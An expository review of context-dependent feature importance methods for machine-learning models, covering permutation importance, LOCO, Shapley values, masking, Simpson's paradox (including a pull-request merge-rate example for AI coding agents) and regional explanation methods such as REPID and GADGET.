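# Context-dependent explanations of machine-learning models: which features matter for which subgroups, and how to read them

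## Background: features, contexts and measures of importance

Feature importance methods measure how much each input, or feature, contributes to a model's predictions or accuracy. A model of heart disease might use age, cholesterol and blood pressure as features. The usual result is a list with one score per feature, averaged over everybody in the data. Such a list describes people badly when a feature matters a great deal for some of them and hardly at all for others. Context-dependent explanations show this variation by giving a feature's importance separately for different subgroups, or as a quantity that changes with age, location or some other circumstance.

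The association between a variant of the ALDH2 gene and cancer risk depends on how much people drink. The ALDH2 enzyme clears acetaldehyde, a carcinogen that the body produces from alcohol, and many East Asians carry a variant that weakens the enzyme. Im, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Alcohol metabolism genes and risks of site‐specific cancers in Chinese adults*, followed 150,722 people for a median of 11 years. Among the men as a whole, cancer risk did not clearly differ between those with one copy of the variant and those with none. Among men who had at some time drunk regularly, carriers of one copy developed oesophageal cancer at about twice the rate of non-carriers (hazard ratio 2.07). Among the other men, carriers had no such increase. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Association of low‐activity ALDH2 and alcohol consumption with risk of esophageal cancer*, had earlier found a ratio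 of 3.31 in the same cohort for men who drank every week, and no association for people who drank less often.

Another reason the overall result is flat is that alcohol makes carriers flush and feel ill, so fewer of them drink. When the study began, 16.5% of men with one copy were regular drinkers, compared with 46% of men with none. The population figure therefore mixes the variant's role among drinkers with its role in keeping people from drinking, and nobody could use that figure alone to separate the two.

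In this example, the genotype is the explanatory feature, written x, whose importance an analyst wants to report. Drinking is the context variable, written z, on which that importance depends. *Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates* (Sristi, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2023) uses age and gender as context for clinical measurements, and the angle of rotation as context for images of the digits 4 and 9. The angle does not indicate which digit an image shows, but it determines which pixels distinguish the two. Alcohol, by contrast,
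 raises cancer risk in its own right. The data do not determine which variable is the feature and which is the context. Im and colleagues also analysed the reverse case, with alcohol as the feature and genotype as the context. Among regular drinkers, the hazard ratio for any cancer at an intake of 280 grams a week or more was 1.27 in non-carriers and 2.40 in carriers of one copy, both relative to non-carriers who drank less.

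### Four measures of a feature's role

Suppose a model f predicts an outcome y from a feature x and the remaining features r. A loss L, such as the squared error, penalises the distance between prediction and outcome, and E stands for the average over all cases. A small simulation from Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, makes it possible to compare the measures on one rule. Three variables w, x and z vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1, and the outcome, apart from random noise with a variance of 1, is

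y = 0.2w − 5x when z is below 0, and y = 0.2w + 5x otherwise.

Permutation importance keeps the trained model as it is and shuffles the values of x among the cases, which gives each case somebody else's value x′. The importance is the resulting rise in loss:

PFI(x) = E[L(y, f(x′, r))] − E[L(y, f(x, r))]

For a model that has learned the rule exactly, shuffling x raises the squared error by 16.7.

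Leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO, removes x from the data, trains a second model g without it, and compares the two:

LOCO(x) = E[L(y, g(r))] − E[L(y, f(x, r))]

When the model is retrained without x, the rise is 8.3, half as much as when x is shuffled. The retrained model has no information about x and predicts a middling value, whereas the original model still makes extreme predictions from the shuffled values. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a software package for such scores, note that a practical drawback of LOCO is having to train a new model for every feature.

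The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a payoff among players. Applied to a prediction, it divides the gap between that prediction and the average prediction among the p features. Let v(S) be the expected prediction when only the features in a set S are known. The share of feature j is a weighted average of what j adds to every set S that lacks it:

φⱼ = Σ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! × (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S))

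The shares add up exactly to the gap. Suppose w = 0, x = 0.8 and z = 0.5, for which the rule predicts 4 against an average of 0. Knowing only x leaves the expected prediction at 0, because x can raise or lower the prediction depending on z. Knowing only z also leaves it at 0. Knowing both brings it to 4, so each feature receives 2. With z = −0.5, the prediction is −4 and each receives −2.

The partial dependence curve belongs to a different family, the feature effects. An analyst sets x to a value t for all N cases, leaves their other features alone, averages the predictions, and repeats this for a range of values:

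PD(t) = (1/N) Σ f(t, rᵢ)

Plotting f(t, rᵢ) against t for a single case i gives an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. Goldstein and colleagues fitted boosted decision trees to 1,000 simulated cases from the rule above. The partial dependence curve for x was nearly flat, as if x did not matter, while the individual curves rose or fell steeply. The same researchers found a milder version of this pattern in Boston housing data. On average, the age of the homes in a district barely affected the predicted price, but the prediction tended to rise with age where homes had many rooms and fall where they had few.

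Permutation importance and LOCO measure the size of a feature's role but not its direction, while the curves show direction and shape. Shapley values also have a sign, but it is easy to misread. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean, so a feature with a positive weight receives a negative Shapley value for anyone below the mean (Främling, 2023, *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*). Främling reserves the word "importance" for the weight and calls the signed quantity "influence". In a student's average grade, for example, the credits of each course determine its importance. Whether its influence is positive or negative depends on the chosen reference, such as the average of the year group.

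### Interaction

Two variables do not interact in a model if their contributions simply add:

f(x, z) = g(x) + h(z)

If a model has the form f(x, z) = g(x) + h(z), the individual curves for x all have the same shape and differ only in height, so their average shows how the prediction changes with x for every individual. A product such as f(x, z) = x·z cannot be written in this form. Its slope in x is z, so describing the effect of x requires a value of z.

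Methods differ in how much of an interaction they credit to each feature. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pure effects, which ignore interactions, full effects, which count them entirely, and partial effects such as the Shapley value, which divide them among the features involved. For the case above with x = 0.8 and z = 0.5, the pure effect of x is 0, the Shapley value is 2 and the full effect is 4. All three are correct for the same model. Among cases with z of at least 0, the rule reduces to 0.2w + 5x, which contains no interaction, so all three methods give 4. This agreement is the main argument for explaining regions separately.

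### Removing a feature when features are correlated

Most of these measures require a prediction with some feature missing, but the model needs a value for every feature. The analyst therefore has to fill in the missing value, which is called masking. Marginal masking draws the value from the whole population, regardless of the other features. Conditional masking draws it from cases that match the known features. The two methods give the same results if the features are independent.

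Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works through the smallest example in which they part. Two features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the model is linear with weights β₁ and β₂. Under marginal masking the Shapley value of the first feature is β₁x₁. Under conditional masking it is

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

If β₁ is 0, the model does not use x₁, and marginal masking gives x₁ no credit. Conditional masking still gives it a credit of (ρ/2)β₂x₁, because x₁ carries information about x₂. This credit is 0.4 when ρ is 0.8 and both β₂ and x₁ are 1. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in American health survey data. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality without body mass index as an input. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index credit, because it correlates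 with waist circumference and the other inputs.

Marginal masking creates cases that cannot exist. If the features are age and possession of a driving licence, it will produce licensed drivers under 16, and the model's output for them is not based on any data. Rozenfeld nevertheless rejects conditional masking outright, arguing that it treats correlation between features as if one caused the other. Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the purpose, and their experiments support this. For loan applicants, replacing the highest-ranked features with average values lowered the predicted risk of default much faster when the ranking used marginal rather than conditional values. In gene data with a simulated outcome that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, conditional values recovered more of the 40. The gene result holds for a sparse model that uses one gene from a correlated group. A model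 that spreads its weights over the group gets some of the same benefit with marginal values, so the advantage of conditional masking depends partly on the model.

### From one score for everybody to one score per prediction

The table lists the main levels of detail an explanation can have, from coarse to fine, using the ALDH2 genotype as the example feature.

| Kind of report | What the reader receives | Question it addresses |
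|---|---|---|
| Global importance | One score per feature | How much does the genotype matter across all men? |
| Regional explanation | One score or effect curve per feature in each region | How much does it matter among regular drinkers, and how much among other men? |
| Contextual importance function | A rule that returns every feature's importance for any value of the context | How does its importance change as weekly intake rises? |
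| Local attribution | One score per feature for one prediction | How much did it add to this man's predicted risk? |

A region is a part of the input space, usually one that simple rules can describe. For example, *Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) plots the effect of the hour on bicycle rentals separately for working days, which have two commuting peaks, and other days, which have a single leisure peak. A contextual importance function doesn't divide the input space into regions. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form as a model whose parameters are a function of context. As Sristi and colleagues note, readers can fix a context and compare features, or fix a feature and follow it across contexts. If the context is alcohol consumption, two men who drink the same amount receive the same importances however much they differ otherwise,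 though their local attributions may well differ.

Local attributions usually measure a different quantity from global importance scores, not the same quantity in finer detail. Permutation importance and LOCO measure lost accuracy, which requires the true outcomes. A local Shapley value divides a prediction among the features, whether or not the prediction is correct. A feature that causes large errors can therefore have large Shapley values without improving accuracy.

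### Explaining a model and explaining the data

The ALDH2 studies estimate how genotype, drinking and cancer are related in people, rather than explain a model's predictions. A bank that must justify refusing an applicant has to explain its own model, including the model's mistakes. Burk and colleagues separate these two aims and place a third between them, which is to measure how much models from a given training procedure rely on a feature when the training data vary.

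An importance score can describe a model accurately but mislead about the world. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) constructs a model that predicts x₁ − x₂, where x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and neither is related to the outcome. The model's prediction is always 0. Shuffling x₁ breaks the match and raises the squared error from 1 to 3, so x₁ receives an importance of 2. This score correctly reflects the model's use of x₁, but it would be wrong to conclude that x₁ is related to the outcome. LOCO can miss a feature that is related to the outcome. When x₁ determines the outcome and x₂ is a noisy copy of x₁, x₂ predicts the outcome well on its own, yet its LOCO score is 0 because it adds no information to x₁. The guide also shows that shuffling and LOCO rank the features of one random forest differently on real data from 731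 days of bicycle rentals.

Most regional methods for context-dependent explanation describe a finished model. Methods that learn coefficients or gates from the context (a gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a feature) instead train a new predictor, and the explanation is part of that predictor. Such an explanation is evidence about the data to the extent that the predictor fits them well. It does not explain a different model that a hospital or bank already uses.

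### What is in dispute

Researchers disagree about whether to group the values of a continuous context into bins. Sristi and colleagues object that the cut points are arbitrary and that binning loses detail. The alcohol data partly support them. The review *ALDH2 polymorphism and alcohol-related cancers in Asians* cites pooled odds ratios for oesophageal cancer in carriers of one copy of 1.21 among people who never drink, 3.79 among light drinkers and 6.50 among heavy drinkers. Dividing people only into drinkers and non-drinkers would hide the difference between light and heavy drinkers. But narrow bins may contain too few cases. When Yu and colleagues divided weekly drinkers into four bands by daily intake, each band had between four and seven cancers among carriers. The hazard ratio in the second band was 6.42, with a confidence interval from 1.01 to 40.79, and they could not show that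 the ratio changed with intake. A smooth function of context avoids cut points, but it would still have to be estimated from the same 21 cancers.

There is even less agreement on what makes an explanation faithful, or true to what the model does. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) consider a model that uses one pair of features when a switch variable is negative and another pair when it is positive. Even when the features are independent and the computation is exact, the local Shapley values for a case on the negative side give credit to the pair that the model did not use for that case. They regard this as a plain error. The credit can also be defended, because a Shapley value compares the case with the whole population, part of which is on the positive side. Whether the credit is a mistake depends on whether faithfulness concerns the model's computation for this case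 or the comparison with the population.

In heart disease data, the method of Sristi and colleagues gave cholesterol weight from about age 50 in men but only past 70 in women. They attribute this difference to the protective effect of oestrogen, and they may be right, but the method's gates only show which inputs helped one network predict one dataset. As Burk and colleagues stress, a high or low importance does not establish a causal effect. Im and colleagues have better grounds for their causal conclusions about alcohol, because people receive their genotype at conception, before any habit could influence it. The cholesterol plot would not give a doctor comparable grounds for deciding not to test a woman of 60.

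## One importance score for the whole population

A global score is useful for decisions that apply to everyone. For example, a hospital designing an intake form, or a laboratory assembling a standard panel of tests, chooses one set of measurements for all patients and needs to know how much accuracy it would lose by leaving one out. The score measures this loss. It also uses every case in the data, and statisticians have developed confidence intervals and hypothesis tests for it.

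### Confidence intervals and tests

Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define importance without reference to any particular model. Let V measure how well a prediction function performs, for instance by its accuracy or by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The importance of a feature x is the performance of the best possible function of all the features, minus the performance of the best possible function that ignores x:

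ψ(x) = V(best function) − V(best function without x)

This is LOCO with ideal models in place of trained ones. Nobody knows the ideal models, so the analyst approximates both with flexible machine learning. A flexible learner performs better on the cases it trained on than on new ones, which biases the estimate. To avoid this bias, the analyst uses cross-fitting, which means dividing the data into, say, five parts, training on four, measuring performance on the fifth, and repeating until each part has been held out once. In simulations with up to 4,000 cases, 95% intervals based on random forests contained the true value as often as they should only with cross-fitting.

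When a feature has no importance, the two performance estimates are almost identical, so their difference does not follow a normal distribution and the usual test gives the wrong rate of false positives. Williamson and colleagues therefore estimate the two performances on separate halves of the data, which makes the test valid but less sensitive. Newer methods try to avoid setting data aside. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) trains many small models on random subsets of the cases and features, so some of the models already leave out x. In a simulation with 50 features and 200 cases, its intervals for the weakest of five relevant features often lay above zero, while intervals from plain data splitting often included zero.

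Williamson and colleagues used their test to find which parts of HIV's envelope protein predict whether the antibody VRC01 neutralises the virus. They tested 13 groups of protein features using data from 611 viruses. To allow for 13 chances of a false positive, they required a p-value below 0.05/13, or 0.0038. Five groups passed when they measured performance by AUC. The sites where the virus binds to the human CD4 receptor had the smallest p-value, about 7 in a billion, and laboratory experiments had already linked mutations there to the antibody's effect.

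If they had wanted separate scores for four regions of the world with equal numbers of viruses, each score would have been based on about 150 viruses. That would have roughly doubled the width of each confidence interval, and each of the 52 tests would have required a p-value below 0.001. Burk and colleagues consider a looser standard sufficient for exploratory work, one that limits the share of false positives among the findings, but each region would still have less data.

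### Deciding which measurement to drop

Under squared error, the population LOCO score is an average of quantities that cannot be negative, one for each combination of values of the other features. If the true score is zero, all of these quantities are zero, so x adds nothing in any subgroup that the other features can describe. A hospital could then drop x for everybody. This holds only if the other features include the context. If x raises the outcome in drinkers and lowers it equally in non-drinkers, and nobody recorded who drinks, the score can be zero although x matters for everyone.

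With real data, an analyst can show that a score is small but not that it is exactly zero. Williamson and colleagues suggest testing whether importance exceeds some minimum that matters scientifically. Such a threshold can screen out a feature that matters a lot for a few people. If x has a variance of 1 and is independent of the other features, a slope of 4 in 1% of people and 0 in the rest gives a LOCO score of 0.16, the same as a slope of 0.4 in everybody.

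Two perfectly correlated features both have a LOCO score of zero, according to *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025), so the hospital may drop either one but not both. An analyst who knows which features are correlated can avoid dropping both by testing them as a group.

In *Inference on summaries of a model-agnostic longitudinal variable importance trajectory*, Williamson, Moodie and colleagues (2023) distinguish this leave-out importance from add-in importance, which measures how much adding x to a small base set of variables, such as age and sex, improves prediction. They study predictors of suicide attempts, including a questionnaire item on suicidal thoughts that patients answer at mental health visits. They argue that low importance can help a clinician decide whether to take an expensive or painful measurement. But importance may change over time.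 In their hypothetical example, one variable is useful at the start but contributes nothing after the second of five time points, so a clinic could stop collecting it then. The variable's mean importance over the five points would not show this drop.

### What averaging removes

In three example models, the prediction is x multiplied by a slope that depends on the context. The feature x has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the context, so shuffling it raises the squared error by twice the square of the slope.

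| Slope of x | Average slope | Rise in squared error after shuffling x |
|---|---|---|
| 2 for everybody | 2 | 8 |
| 4 for a quarter of people, 0 for the rest | 1 | 8 |
| 2 for half of people, −2 for the other half | 0 | 8 |

In the third model, the positive and negative slopes cancel, so the average slope is zero, as if x had no effect. The loss-based score avoids this cancellation, but it is 8 for all three models. In the second model, the loss rises by 32 in one quarter of the population and doesn't rise in the rest, which averages to 8. Splitting the score by subgroup would reveal this difference. It would still not distinguish the third model from the first, because squaring removes the sign of the slope. To tell those two apart, readers need the slope in each half of the population.

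Cancellation of this kind may occur in real data. *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (2023) reports that, in a dataset on school students, the number of absences had almost no importance overall but had a strongly negative association with performance in one subgroup. Membership in this subgroup depended mainly on whether a student's parents lived together and whether the family lived in a rural area. However, the researchers found the subgroup by searching for large differences, and such a search tends to exaggerate the differences it finds.

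Printing the spread of the individual effects next to their average is a simple precaution. *fmeffects* (2023), a software package, does this for a model of bicycle rentals. A one-unit rise in temperature lowered predicted rentals by more than 20 in a quarter of the cases and raised them by more than 108 in another quarter. A spread that wide is a reason to look for subgroups, though it does not identify them. According to *RHALE* (2023), common interaction indices such as the H-statistic have the same limitation, because they measure how strongly two features interact but not where the effect changes.

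### Is the best fixed gate an average?

Sristi and colleagues give the link between global and contextual importance a mathematical form. In their method, each feature's gate is open with probability π. A global selector learns one π per feature. Their contextual selector uses a second network, a hypernetwork, to set π(z) from the context z. Their theorem states that in linear regression the best fixed gates are the average of the best contextual gates:

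π(fixed) = E[π(z)]

A feature that is essential for half the population and useless for the other half would then have a fixed gate of 0.5, the same as a feature whose gate is half open for everybody.

The proof, in the paper's appendix, starts from the fact that under squared loss the best prediction is the expected outcome given the inputs. For a linear model with weights θ, averaging over the random opening and closing of the gates gives a prediction of Σ θⱼxⱼπⱼ with fixed gates and Σ θⱼxⱼπⱼ(z) with contextual ones. The proof averages the contextual prediction over z and equates the result with the fixed one for every x. These steps require more than linearity and squared loss:

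- The same weights θ must be best in both problems.
- The penalty that both training objectives place on open gates must make no difference to the solution.
- The features must be independent of the context, because the proof holds x constant while averaging over all contexts.

The requirement of equal weights fails in an example from the same appendix. Apart from noise, the outcome is x₁ + x₂ in one context and x₃ + x₄ in the other, and the two contexts are equally common. The best contextual selector opens two gates in each context and gives every feature a weight of 1, so each gate is open half the time. Without the context, the best linear prediction multiplies each of the four features by 0.5. A fixed selector can produce this 0.5 multiplier with half-open gates and weights of 1, or with open gates and weights of 0.5.

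Training distinguishes between these options because it averages the error over the random gates. If the features have variance 1, half-open gates give a squared error of 2 beyond the noise, which is no better than predicting zero for everyone, while open gates give 1. The best fixed gates are therefore 1 as long as the penalty per open gate is below 0.25, whereas the contextual gates average 0.5. The coefficient (weight times gate) does average correctly, since 0.5 is the mean of 1 and 0.

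Fixed gates can therefore select every feature that matters in at least one context. The experiment with rotated digits fits this pattern, although its prediction model is nonlinear. The fixed selector kept about 585 of the 784 pixels and the contextual selector about 247, with nearly the same accuracy (98.6% and 98.7%).

### Simpson's paradox

Even a pooled coefficient correctly averages the coefficients from each context only if the features are independent of the context. If a feature varies more in one context than in another, its pooled coefficient gives that context more weight. If the feature also tends to be higher in contexts where the outcome is lower, its pooled coefficient can be negative even though its coefficient within every context is positive, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

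Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, found a reversal of this type in 71,677 pull requests by six AI coding agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, which the project's maintainers merge or turn down. Some pull requests carry a "Co-Authored-By" trailer, a line that credits a co-author and that the agent may insert itself. Maintainers merged 55.6% of the pull requests with a trailer and 77.5% of those without, a gap of −21.8 percentage points. Most agents had a gap in the other direction:

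| Agent | Share of all pull requests | Share with trailer | Merged, with trailer | Merged, without | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 49.6% | 1.2% | 79.3% | 82.9% | −3.6 |
| Copilot | 32.8% | 89.8% | 55.1% | 13.2% | +41.9 |
| Devin | 8.6% | 95.7% | 56.2% | 29.4% | +26.8 |
| Cursor | 5.7% | 84.6% | 50.8% | 61.4% | −10.6 |
| Claude Code | 2.7% | 78.4% | 65.6% | 64.8% | +0.9 |
| Google Jules | 0.7% | 3.3% | 62.5% | 58.0% | +4.5 |

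Codex accounts for about 89% of the pull requests without a trailer, and Copilot for about 65% of those with one, so the pooled comparison is largely between Codex and Copilot. Removing Codex changes the gap to +23.7 points, while giving all six agents equal shares makes it −10.0. The gaps for Codex and Cursor run in the same direction as the pooled gap, so this is not the textbook form of Simpson's paradox, in which every subgroup's gap runs in the opposite direction.

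A prediction model trained on the pooled data has the same problem. In a logistic regression on the size of the change, the number of commits, the number of reviews and the trailer, the trailer had a coefficient of −1.09, which cuts the odds of merging to about a third. When Yu, Liu and Zhang added the agent, the project's earlier activity, the type of task and details of the workflow, the coefficient rose to +1.44, which multiplies the odds by about four.

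The +1.44 does not measure the trailer's real effect, because Copilot's pull requests without a trailer are mostly drafts with a single commit. Among its pull requests with several commits, and within the same project, the gap between those with and without a trailer was −1.1 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Estimates that adjusted for agent, task, size, commits and project activity ranged from −1.3 to +1.7 points, and every confidence interval included zero. With all the context in the model, shuffling the trailer lowered AUC by only 0.002. The pooled coefficient misrepresented most of the agents, but the contextual one depends just as much on which variables the analyst includes. Yao and colleagues point out more generally that an analyst cannot infer the relationships within subgroups from outcomes alone. The analyst also needs data on whatever distinguishes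 the subgroups, and has to assume that nothing important is missing.

### A formal definition of context dependence

Comparing the global score with a separate score for each context seems an obvious way to detect context dependence. Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2016), in *Context-dependent feature analysis with random forests*, show that it can fail. Their definition uses mutual information, I(Y; X), which is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about the outcome Y. Let B be any set of the other inputs, possibly empty, and b a set of values for them. X is context-dependent if, for at least one choice of B and b and at least one context value c,

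I(Y; X | B = b, context = c) ≠ I(Y; X | B = b)

The definition compares knowing the context with ignoring it, not one context with another. Suppose Y equals X in one context and the opposite of X in the other. X provides one bit of information about Y in each context, so comparing the contexts shows no difference. If the context is ignored and both are equally likely, X provides no information about Y.

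Sutera and colleagues also prove that a context variable is irrelevant to the outcome exactly when it by itself carries no information about the outcome and no input is context-dependent. An analyst can therefore first run an ordinary importance analysis with the context as an input, and stop if the context is irrelevant. Irrelevance is a strict condition. The angle of the rotated digits, for example, is relevant because it is informative in combination with the pixels.

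Their counterexample has two binary inputs, X₁ and X₂, a binary context, and an outcome Y with four possible values. All combinations of inputs and context are equally likely. When X₂ equals the context, Y equals X₁, so it is 0 or 1. Otherwise, Y is 2 or 3 at random. The table shows how many bits of information X₁ provides about Y.

| | X₂ = 0 | X₂ = 1 | Average over X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
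| Context 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Context ignored | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

X₁ is context-dependent because the context determines which value of X₂ it matters for. Yet its score is 0.5 both in each context and overall. A score for one context is an average over everything else that varies within that context, so cancellation can occur there just as it does in the whole population.

Separate scores are also hard to compare in practice. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the cases by the value of one input at a time. If an analyst trains one forest per context, the trees split the data differently, so part of any difference in scores between contexts comes from the trees.

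Sutera and colleagues instead train one forest on all the cases, without the context as an input. At every node t where a tree splits on X, they measure the information that X supplies about Y twice, once with all the cases at that node and once with only those from context c. They add up the absolute differences, weighted by the share p(t) of cases that reach the node, and average over the trees:

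score(X, c) = average over trees of Σ p(t) × |I(Y; X | t) − I(Y; X | t, context = c)|

Taking absolute values prevents opposite differences from cancelling. In the four-valued example, half of the randomly built trees split on X₂ first. In those trees, the difference for X₁ is 0.5 at both child nodes, so the score is 0.25 instead of 0. With unlimited data and unlimited random trees, the score is zero in every context if and only if X is context-independent. Small samples produce positive scores by chance, so the researchers shuffle the context values 1,000 times and count how often a shuffled score exceeds the real one.

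A feature's importance can change between contexts even when the feature itself does not. In an artificial problem based on a seven-segment digital display, three segments become useless in the second context while the other four work as before. The importance of the first segment, one of these four, rises from 0.41 to 0.62 because the broken segments no longer supply some of the same information.

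The evidence from real data is weaker. Sutera and colleagues predicted the site of the original tumour in 132 patients with metastases, using sex as the context. The tumour's tissue type had an importance of 0.35 overall, 0.14 among women and 0.40 among men, and none of the 1,000 shuffles produced as high a score for women. In gene data from 113 brain tumours of two subtypes, the node-by-node score flagged 49 context-dependent links between genes in one subtype and 26 in the other, while separate forests flagged 3 and 4. The researchers attribute the difference to greater sensitivity. But 32 genes form 992 ordered pairs, and at the 5% significance level they used, about 50 would pass in each subtype by chance, so the counts are weak evidence that the links are real.

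The theory also covers only categorical inputs and contexts, so an analyst would have to divide age or weekly alcohol intake into intervals before applying the definition.

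## Separate explanations for regions and subgroups

Regional methods use the model's behaviour to search for boundaries between regions, so the analyst does not have to choose them beforehand. The goal is a small number of regions, each with a short description, in which the model behaves simply enough for one ordinary plot or score per feature to summarise it.

People who favour this approach want rules that a colleague can read and check. Remil, Bendimerad and colleagues (2021) describe this need at their company in *Interpretable Summaries of Black Box Incident Triaging with Subgroup Discovery*. The company maintains business software on more than 1,000 servers, and a neural network trained on 170,000 incident reports predicts which of 30 services should handle a new incident. Engineers on call have no time to read a separate explanation for every prediction. The method therefore groups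 incidents whose predictions have similar explanations, and gives each group one shared explanation and a rule that separates it from the rest. In a small illustration, seven incidents form three groups. One group contains weekend incidents whose summaries do not include the word "java". For all of them, the words "disk", "swap" and "full" make the same service more likely.

According to *fmeffects*, a useful set of subgroups should cover all the data, have similar effects within each subgroup and different effects between subgroups, and stay much the same when the data change slightly. The last requirement is hard to meet because the decision trees usually used to find subgroups can split quite differently on a slightly different sample.

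### Recursive partitioning with REPID

*REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) finds regions for one feature x at a time. It starts from the individual curves for x, which all have the same shape if x does not interact with any other feature. It then splits the data so that the curves within each part are more alike.

The method first subtracts from each curve its own mean, because differences in height have nothing to do with the effect of x. Let cᵢ(t) be the centred curve of case i at the value t, and c̄(t) the average of these curves within a region. The quantity to minimise is

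R(region) = Σₜ Σᵢ (cᵢ(t) − c̄(t))²

where the sums run over a grid of values t and over all the cases in the region. The researchers prove that only interactions involving x contribute to R. If R is zero, the average curve has exactly the same shape as every individual curve in the region.

The search for regions works like the training of a decision tree:

1. Take every feature other than x and every value at which it could divide the cases into a lower and an upper part. For a categorical feature, try every way of dividing the categories in two.
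2. For each of these candidate splits, compute R in both parts and add the two results.
3. Keep the split with the lowest total.
4. Repeat the search inside each part until no split lowers the total any further, or until the parts reach a limit that the analyst set in advance.

A simulation from the same paper shows what the search does. Apart from noise, the outcome is 0.2z₁ plus x times a slope, and the slope depends on a continuous variable z₁ and a binary variable z₂:

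| Slope of x | z₁ ≤ 0 | z₁ > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| z₂ = 1 | −8 | 0 |
| z₂ = 0 | 8 | 16 |

The four combinations are equally common, so the average slope is 4, which is wrong for all four. For straight lines, R is proportional to the number of cases times the variance of their slopes. That variance is 80 in the whole population. Splitting on z₂ lowers it to 16, while splitting on z₁ lowers it only to 64 at z₁ = 0 and about 75 at z₁ = 0.5. The search therefore splits on z₂ first. It then splits each half at z₁ = 0, which brings the variance to zero and leaves four regions with one straight line each. The algorithm finds these splits without z₁ and z₂ being specified as the context variables, and the size of each reduction ranks the interactions by strength.

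These figures apply to the exact rule. A trained model has small irregularities, so some split will nearly always lower R a little, and the analyst's limit then determines the number of regions. The search can also stop too early because it considers only one split at a time. Suppose the slope of x is 1 when z₁ and z₂ have the same sign and −1 when their signs differ. Splitting on either variable alone leaves both slopes equally common in each half, so R does not fall and the search ends with a single region. Two rounds of splitting would have separated the slopes perfectly.

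### One set of regions for several features

REPID usually produces different regions for different features, so a reader who wants to understand ten features may have to remember ten partitions of the data. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with GADGET, which looks for one set of regions that suits several features at once. GADGET follows the same steps as REPID but minimises the sum of R over all the features the analyst has selected.

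A shared partition can require more plots than a separate partition for each feature. If the effect of x₁ depends only on age and the effect of x₂ only on location, separate partitions give two curves for each feature, four in total. A shared partition needs four regions with two curves each. Half of these eight curves are duplicates, but the reader can look up a person's region once and read every effect from it.

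GADGET also works with effect measures other than partial dependence. One is accumulated local effects (ALE), which measures how the prediction changes over short intervals of x, using only the cases whose real values lie in each interval, and adds up these changes. This avoids the unrealistic combinations of correlated features that REPID creates by moving x across its whole range for every case. Another option is to plot a feature's Shapley values against the feature itself. The search provably reduces interactions for any effect measure that splits into a part due to the feature alone and parts due to its interactions. PINT, a permutation procedure introduced with GADGET, detects which features interact.

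FD-Trees (Laberge et al., 2024) also use a single division of the data for all features. They search for regions where partial dependence, Shapley values and a permutation-based measure give similar results.

### Clustering the explanations

Another way to form groups is to compute an explanation for every case and cluster the explanations. Goldstein and colleagues suggested clustering individual curves but left it to later research. For *VINE*, Britton (2019) tried several clustering algorithms and chose agglomerative clustering, which starts with each curve in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. VINE compares curves by their slopes and shows one central curve per cluster.

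A cluster is only a list of cases, so VINE describes each one by training a tree with a single split to separate its members from all other cases. It then merges clusters whose splits are nearly the same. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio point out that these rules often overlap, so one case can satisfy several of them. When they applied VINE to a random forest trained on their simulated data, two clusters separated the curves sensibly by z₂. With five clusters, which VINE merged into three, some groups still contained curves of clearly different shapes, and the average curve represented them poorly. The analyst has to choose the number of clusters, and VINE gives no indication that two is better than five.

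CohEx, which Meng and colleagues published in 2025, clusters the explanations of all features together, mainly using Shapley values. Like GADGET, it produces one set of groups, but again there is no guarantee that a simple rule describes them. Remil and colleagues make the same objection to earlier clustering methods, which identify the kinds of explanation that exist but not when each one holds.

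Clustering Shapley values can also group cases that a reader would want to keep apart. In the rule from Goldstein and colleagues, the slope of x is 5 when z is at least 0 and −5 otherwise. With w = 0, a case with x = 0.8 and z = 0.5 has a prediction of 4, and x and z each have a Shapley value of 2. A case with x = −0.8 and z = −0.5 has the same prediction and the same Shapley values. Any clustering of these values groups the two cases, although raising x would raise the first prediction and lower the second. REPID separates them with its first split because it compares whole curves.

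Clustering has an advantage when the true groups have a complicated shape. A tree that splits on one feature at a time can only approximate a diagonal or curved boundary with many small steps, whereas a cluster can have any shape. But clustering doesn't give the reader the short rules that were the reason for using regions.

### Splitting where two explanations disagree

GRANITE, by Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, includes all of the above methods as special cases. Different explanation methods can give the same feature different scores. When the methods measure the same thing, such as single predictions or overall accuracy, their scores differ because they treat interactions differently or because they fill in missing features differently. The analyst chooses two methods that differ in one of these ways, and the algorithm searches for regions where they agree.

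For two methods that give a feature j the scores φⱼ and φ′ⱼ, the disagreement in a region is

D(region) = average over cases of Σⱼ (φⱼ − φ′ⱼ)²

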